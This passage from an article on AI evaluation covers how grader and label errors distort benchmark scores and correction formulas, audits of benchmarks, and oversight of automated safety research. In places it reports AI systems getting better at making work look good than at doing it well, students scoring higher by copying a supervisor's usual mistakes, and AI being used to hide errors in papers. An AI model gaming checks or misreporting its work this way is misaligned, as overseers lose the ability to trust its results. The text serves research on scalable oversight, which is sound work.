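A less accurate student therefore scores higher if its additional shared errors exceed half the difference in accuracy. Here the student is 10 points less accurate but shares 6 points more of the errors, so its measured accuracy is 2 points higher. If there are more than two possible answers, two wrong answers may not match, so a shared misconception distorts the score more than shared difficulty does.

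The performance gap recovered (PGR) can be even further off, because label errors affect all three scores used to compute it. In the running example, two fresh supervisor labels agree on 80.4% of the questions, so the supervisor's measured accuracy is 80.4%. The measured ceiling is 85% and the second student scores 87%, which gives a PGR of 144% instead of the true 33%. If the supervisor always gives the same answer to a question, it scores 100% against its own labels and no student can appear to beat it.

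### Correcting for the grader's errors

Developers can undo the distortion if they know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake. Let r be the share of right answers that the grader accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and q the share of all the student's answers that it accepts. Then

q = rθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

If a grader accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 72% of a student's answers, the student is right (72 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 70% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models that grade other models. The formula resembles a method from the 1970s for estimating how common a disease is from an unreliable screening test.

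The correction multiplies uncertainty in q by 1 ÷ (r − f). On a set of questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones, so each percentage point of uncertainty in q becomes 2.3 points in θ. Developers must also estimate r and f from answers that people have checked, and more automated grading does not reduce the uncertainty in those estimates. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of student and grader on text questions. Only six pairs would need fewer human labels to calibrate the grader than to check a random sample of the student's answers directly. On the questions with images, none of the 56 pairs would. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's text answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a grader that accepted every answer would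 have been about 80% accurate.

The formula also requires the checked answers to be representative, separately among right answers and wrong ones. Easy problems usually aren't representative of hard ones. Suppose the supervisor in the running example grades an answer by labeling the question and accepting the answer if it matches. On hard questions, the correction gives:

| | Student that reports the truth | Student that gives the supervisor's usual answer |
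|---|---|---|
| Share of answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected with rates from easy questions (r = 98%, f = 2%) | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected with rates from hard questions (r = 40%, f = 60%) | 100% | 0% |

The grader is nearly perfect on easy questions, so a correction based on its rates there changes almost nothing. Using its rates on hard questions instead recovers the truth exactly, even though the grader is wrong more often than right. But estimating those rates requires true labels for hard questions.

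Even when the calibration problems match in difficulty, the estimate can be wrong if the answers come from a weaker student. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that one grader accepted 32% of a small model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems but 83% of a stronger model's. Suppose this grader accepts 90% of right solutions from either model, and the stronger model is right half the time. The grader would then accept 86.5% of the stronger model's solutions. Correcting that figure with the small model's acceptance rates would give an estimated accuracy of 94%.

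Human errors can also hide a grader's errors. Suppose a student is right half the time, and a person and an automated grader both accept every right answer and the same 30% of wrong ones. They agree on everything, so the grader appears perfect, and the correction leaves the student's score at 65% instead of lowering it to 50%. Choi and colleagues show how to allow for human error, but their method requires the human error rates and assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the grader's, both among right answers and among wrong ones. If the human error rates are unknown, one human label per answer does not determine the student's accuracy.

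### What happened when researchers corrected benchmark labels

Audits of published benchmarks show how large these distortions can be. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts and language models check it. They confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These are some of the scores on the text-only questions, before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions for which the reviewers changed the problem or the answer:

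| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

The models' ranking on the full set stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 went from third to first on the changed questions. Some of the gains come from clearer problem statements rather than corrected answers. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped check the answers and propose repairs, so the new answers may favor answers that models already gave.

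In an older audit, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in samples from four datasets about whether one text supports another. They then ranked nine models by AUC against the original and the corrected labels. DeBERTa-v3, which they had trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. The AUC of the only other model trained on those datasets also fell, from 0.93 to 0.91, while the AUC of each of the seven untrained on them rose. This is what one would expect if the trained models had learned some of the labels' mistakes.

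But the audit's method may also have favored the language models. The experts reviewed only the examples on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label. When the models made the same mistake as the label, the wrong label stayed in the "corrected" set and the models' answers were still scored as correct. Any audit that looks for errors where models fail has this problem, which partly explains why scores tend to rise afterwards. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing flagged tasks raised average scores on all five of the benchmarks it compared.

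In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 61% of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11% of all the pictures. A student that correctly classified the pictures that all 66 got wrong could therefore be marked wrong on many of them because of the labels.

The same study shows how much a model's score can depend on the way researchers correct a benchmark. On part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the researcher accepted newly identified objects as well as the original labels. When he accepted only objects that people had found in the picture, and dropped pictures without any suitable object, the score rose by just one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its apparent errors but lost it for 13% of its apparent successes, where it had named an object that wasn't there, and these changes nearly cancelled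 out. A nearly unchanged score can therefore hide many label errors, including some that the model shares.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that one reward model agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the questions the audit identified as mislabeled, compared with 38% for similar models. Land suggests that the model may have seen the benchmark in training or been tuned too closely to it. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels were wrong, this extra agreement would raise the model's score by four points relative to similar models.

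### Finding trusted answers

The most direct solution is to have experts settle the answers to a random sample of hard questions. Even 100 questions are enough to keep the standard error of a student's accuracy to at most 5 percentage points. In simulations, Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 questions from 200 checked answers, with a typical error of about 2.5 points. They grouped the answers by the model's confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. The estimate stays valid even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only affects how the answers are grouped.

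This assumes the experts can settle every question in the sample. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could not settle 28% of their sample, in some cases because experts disagreed or because the question needed knowledge the reviewers lacked. If a student is right on 70% of the settled questions, its accuracy on the whole set could be anywhere from 51% to 78%. Dropping the unsettled questions gives a single figure but leaves out the questions most likely to be beyond the supervisor.

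As in the tests proposed earlier, researchers can also use supervisors who are weaker than the best available experts, such as non-specialists who label biology questions that biologists can answer. Researchers can then measure the student's true accuracy, the supervisor's error rates and how often the two make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such experiments. To apply the results to experts who supervise a more capable model, researchers must assume that the experts' errors will resemble the non-specialists' errors, but models may have learned more about the experts' mistakes.

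Some correct answers become available later, so Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing models on research projects that finished after the models' training data ended. A model could predict the results, or continue the project from the researchers' notes. The answers then come from what happened instead of from a supervisor, but an outcome can still mislead. A treatment can work for a reason other than the one the student gave, and a system can behave well because nothing tested its weak point.

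In other cases, waiting for the outcome is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. The most direct way to learn whether a model would misuse control of a power grid is to give it control of one. Researchers use simulations instead, and then someone has to judge whether the model would behave the same way in reality.

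### Consistency and agreement

Consistency checks can put a lower bound on a student's error rate without any true answers. If a student answers yes to a question and no to the same question in different words, exactly one answer is wrong. So if the two answers differ on a share d of the questions, at least d ÷ 2 of all the answers are wrong. In the running example, two fresh supervisor labels disagree on 19.6% of the questions, so the supervisor's error rate is at least 9.8%, compared with an actual rate of 15%.

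The bound works in only one direction. A student that always gives the supervisor's usual answer never contradicts itself, so the check finds nothing, even though the student is wrong on every hard question. More elaborate checks can find more errors. In one chemistry question from Humanity's Last Exam, the molecular masses could not add up to the stated total. This contradiction proved that the question contained an error, but the reviewers still needed to know the correct masses to repair it.

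Asking several judges is another way to find errors, and it works well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. But suppose 10% of wrong answers fool every judge, and each judge independently accepts 11% of the rest. Each judge still accepts about 20% of wrong answers, but all three now accept the same wrong answer about 10% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 10%.

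Even judges from different companies may miss the same errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for mislabeled pictures, and a picture counted as mislabeled only if both said so. On ImageNet pictures that earlier models had found difficult, they caught 68% of the errors. On ImageNet-A, another set of difficult pictures, they caught only one of the 14 errors that a person found. Correcting their counts with error rates from the first set suggested that at most 3% of ImageNet-A was mislabeled, while the person's labels suggested 10%. Requiring both judges to agree makes missed errors more likely, but it doesn't explain why they missed so many more on ImageNet-A. The 10% figure is somewhat uncertain, because it comes from one person who could not decide on 60 of 200 pictures.

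Automatic checks can share errors with the answers they are supposed to check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited tests in which a model must apply a written policy, and found some mistakes that affected both the reference answers and the replay meant to verify them. For example, if a program applies a baggage rule incorrectly, running it again will produce the same wrong fee. Agreement between judges is more informative when they use different evidence or methods, such as a calculation and an experiment.

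### Formal proof

In mathematics, a computer can check an answer that no person could have found. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. For the formal statement, f is effectively zero, and the check does not become less reliable when the mathematics gets harder for people.

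Recent results show that proofs can be reliably labeled even when nobody had solved the problem and a supervisor had no correct answer to copy. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both come with Lean versions. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, reports that the main result is proved in Lean. The same week, Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas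 y sus fronteras, 2026), a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a correct textbook formula can become false if it is translated carelessly. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent of a matrix cannot be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. If a formal definition of "computed" accidentally left out some of the permitted operations, the theorem would be easier to prove, but proving it would not settle the original question. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but reviewers can all misunderstand them in the same way.

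The labels are also one-sided, because an accepted proof shows that a statement is true but a failed attempt does not show that it is false. The number of open problems a model settles is therefore a lower bound on what it can do, and it does not show how often the model's unproved claims are right. Researchers could estimate this accuracy by recording the model's yes-or-no predictions and scoring those that a proof or disproof later settles, though these may be easier than the rest.

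### Research that is hard to check

Most research questions have no formal statement. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment supports a conclusion, or whether a test of honesty measures honesty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating safety research could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong assessments, even if the AI agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot safely test an advanced system in situations where it could cause serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence and judge how relevant it is. If that judgment is systematically flawed, the research and its review can contain the same undetected errors.

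Combining the results creates another opportunity for error. Suppose ten papers report favorable results about a new model, and each result would be certain if the model were safe but have only a 50% chance if it were not. Starting from even odds, ten independent results raise the odds that the model is safe to 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that an unsafe model would pass every test if it were. The chance that an unsafe model produces all ten results is then

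0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

so the odds are only about 10 to 1. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave them there. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be stronger in AI-generated research, because the agents share weights and training data. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. They argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because a wrong assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

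*Alignment is not solved*, an earlier and more optimistic essay, points out that much safety research already has measurable goals, such as PGR for weak supervision and automated audits for the behavior of current models. It also argues that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, which could then work on harder problems and whose work they could still understand. PGR, however, can be measured only where someone has the true answers. One method that AI agents discovered had a PGR of 0.78 on a benchmark but made almost no difference on production data. The essay also says that its author's team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria. A comment on the essay adds that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this correction may not happen if one model does most of the work.

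*Can we safely automate alignment research*, another essay that predates the paper, separates empirical work from conceptual work. It predicts that people will evaluate AI safety experiments about as well as they evaluate ordinary science, but will have more trouble when they can check an argument only by thinking about it. Anthropic has since provided some support for the first half of this view. Its AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception and flattery. The best method also did well in a separate behavioral audit and on a model 4.5 times larger, so it had not merely been fitted to the original tests. These results are good evidence about behavior researchers can observe, but researchers still have to judge how the model would act in situations they cannot safely test.

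Some readers of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues replied that people will trust AI-generated research less. That would make people less overconfident, but they would learn less from good work too. It is also hard to judge how much to discount the research. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where it is hard to check. A discount based on last year's models could therefore be too small for this year's. Using a second copy of the AI as a reviewer helps, but has systematic limitations.

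Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team would use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with AI assistance. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the share that the second team misses directly measures f for difficult research. The measurement covers only the kinds of error that the first team thought of planting, so it would exclude any error that both teams would overlook.
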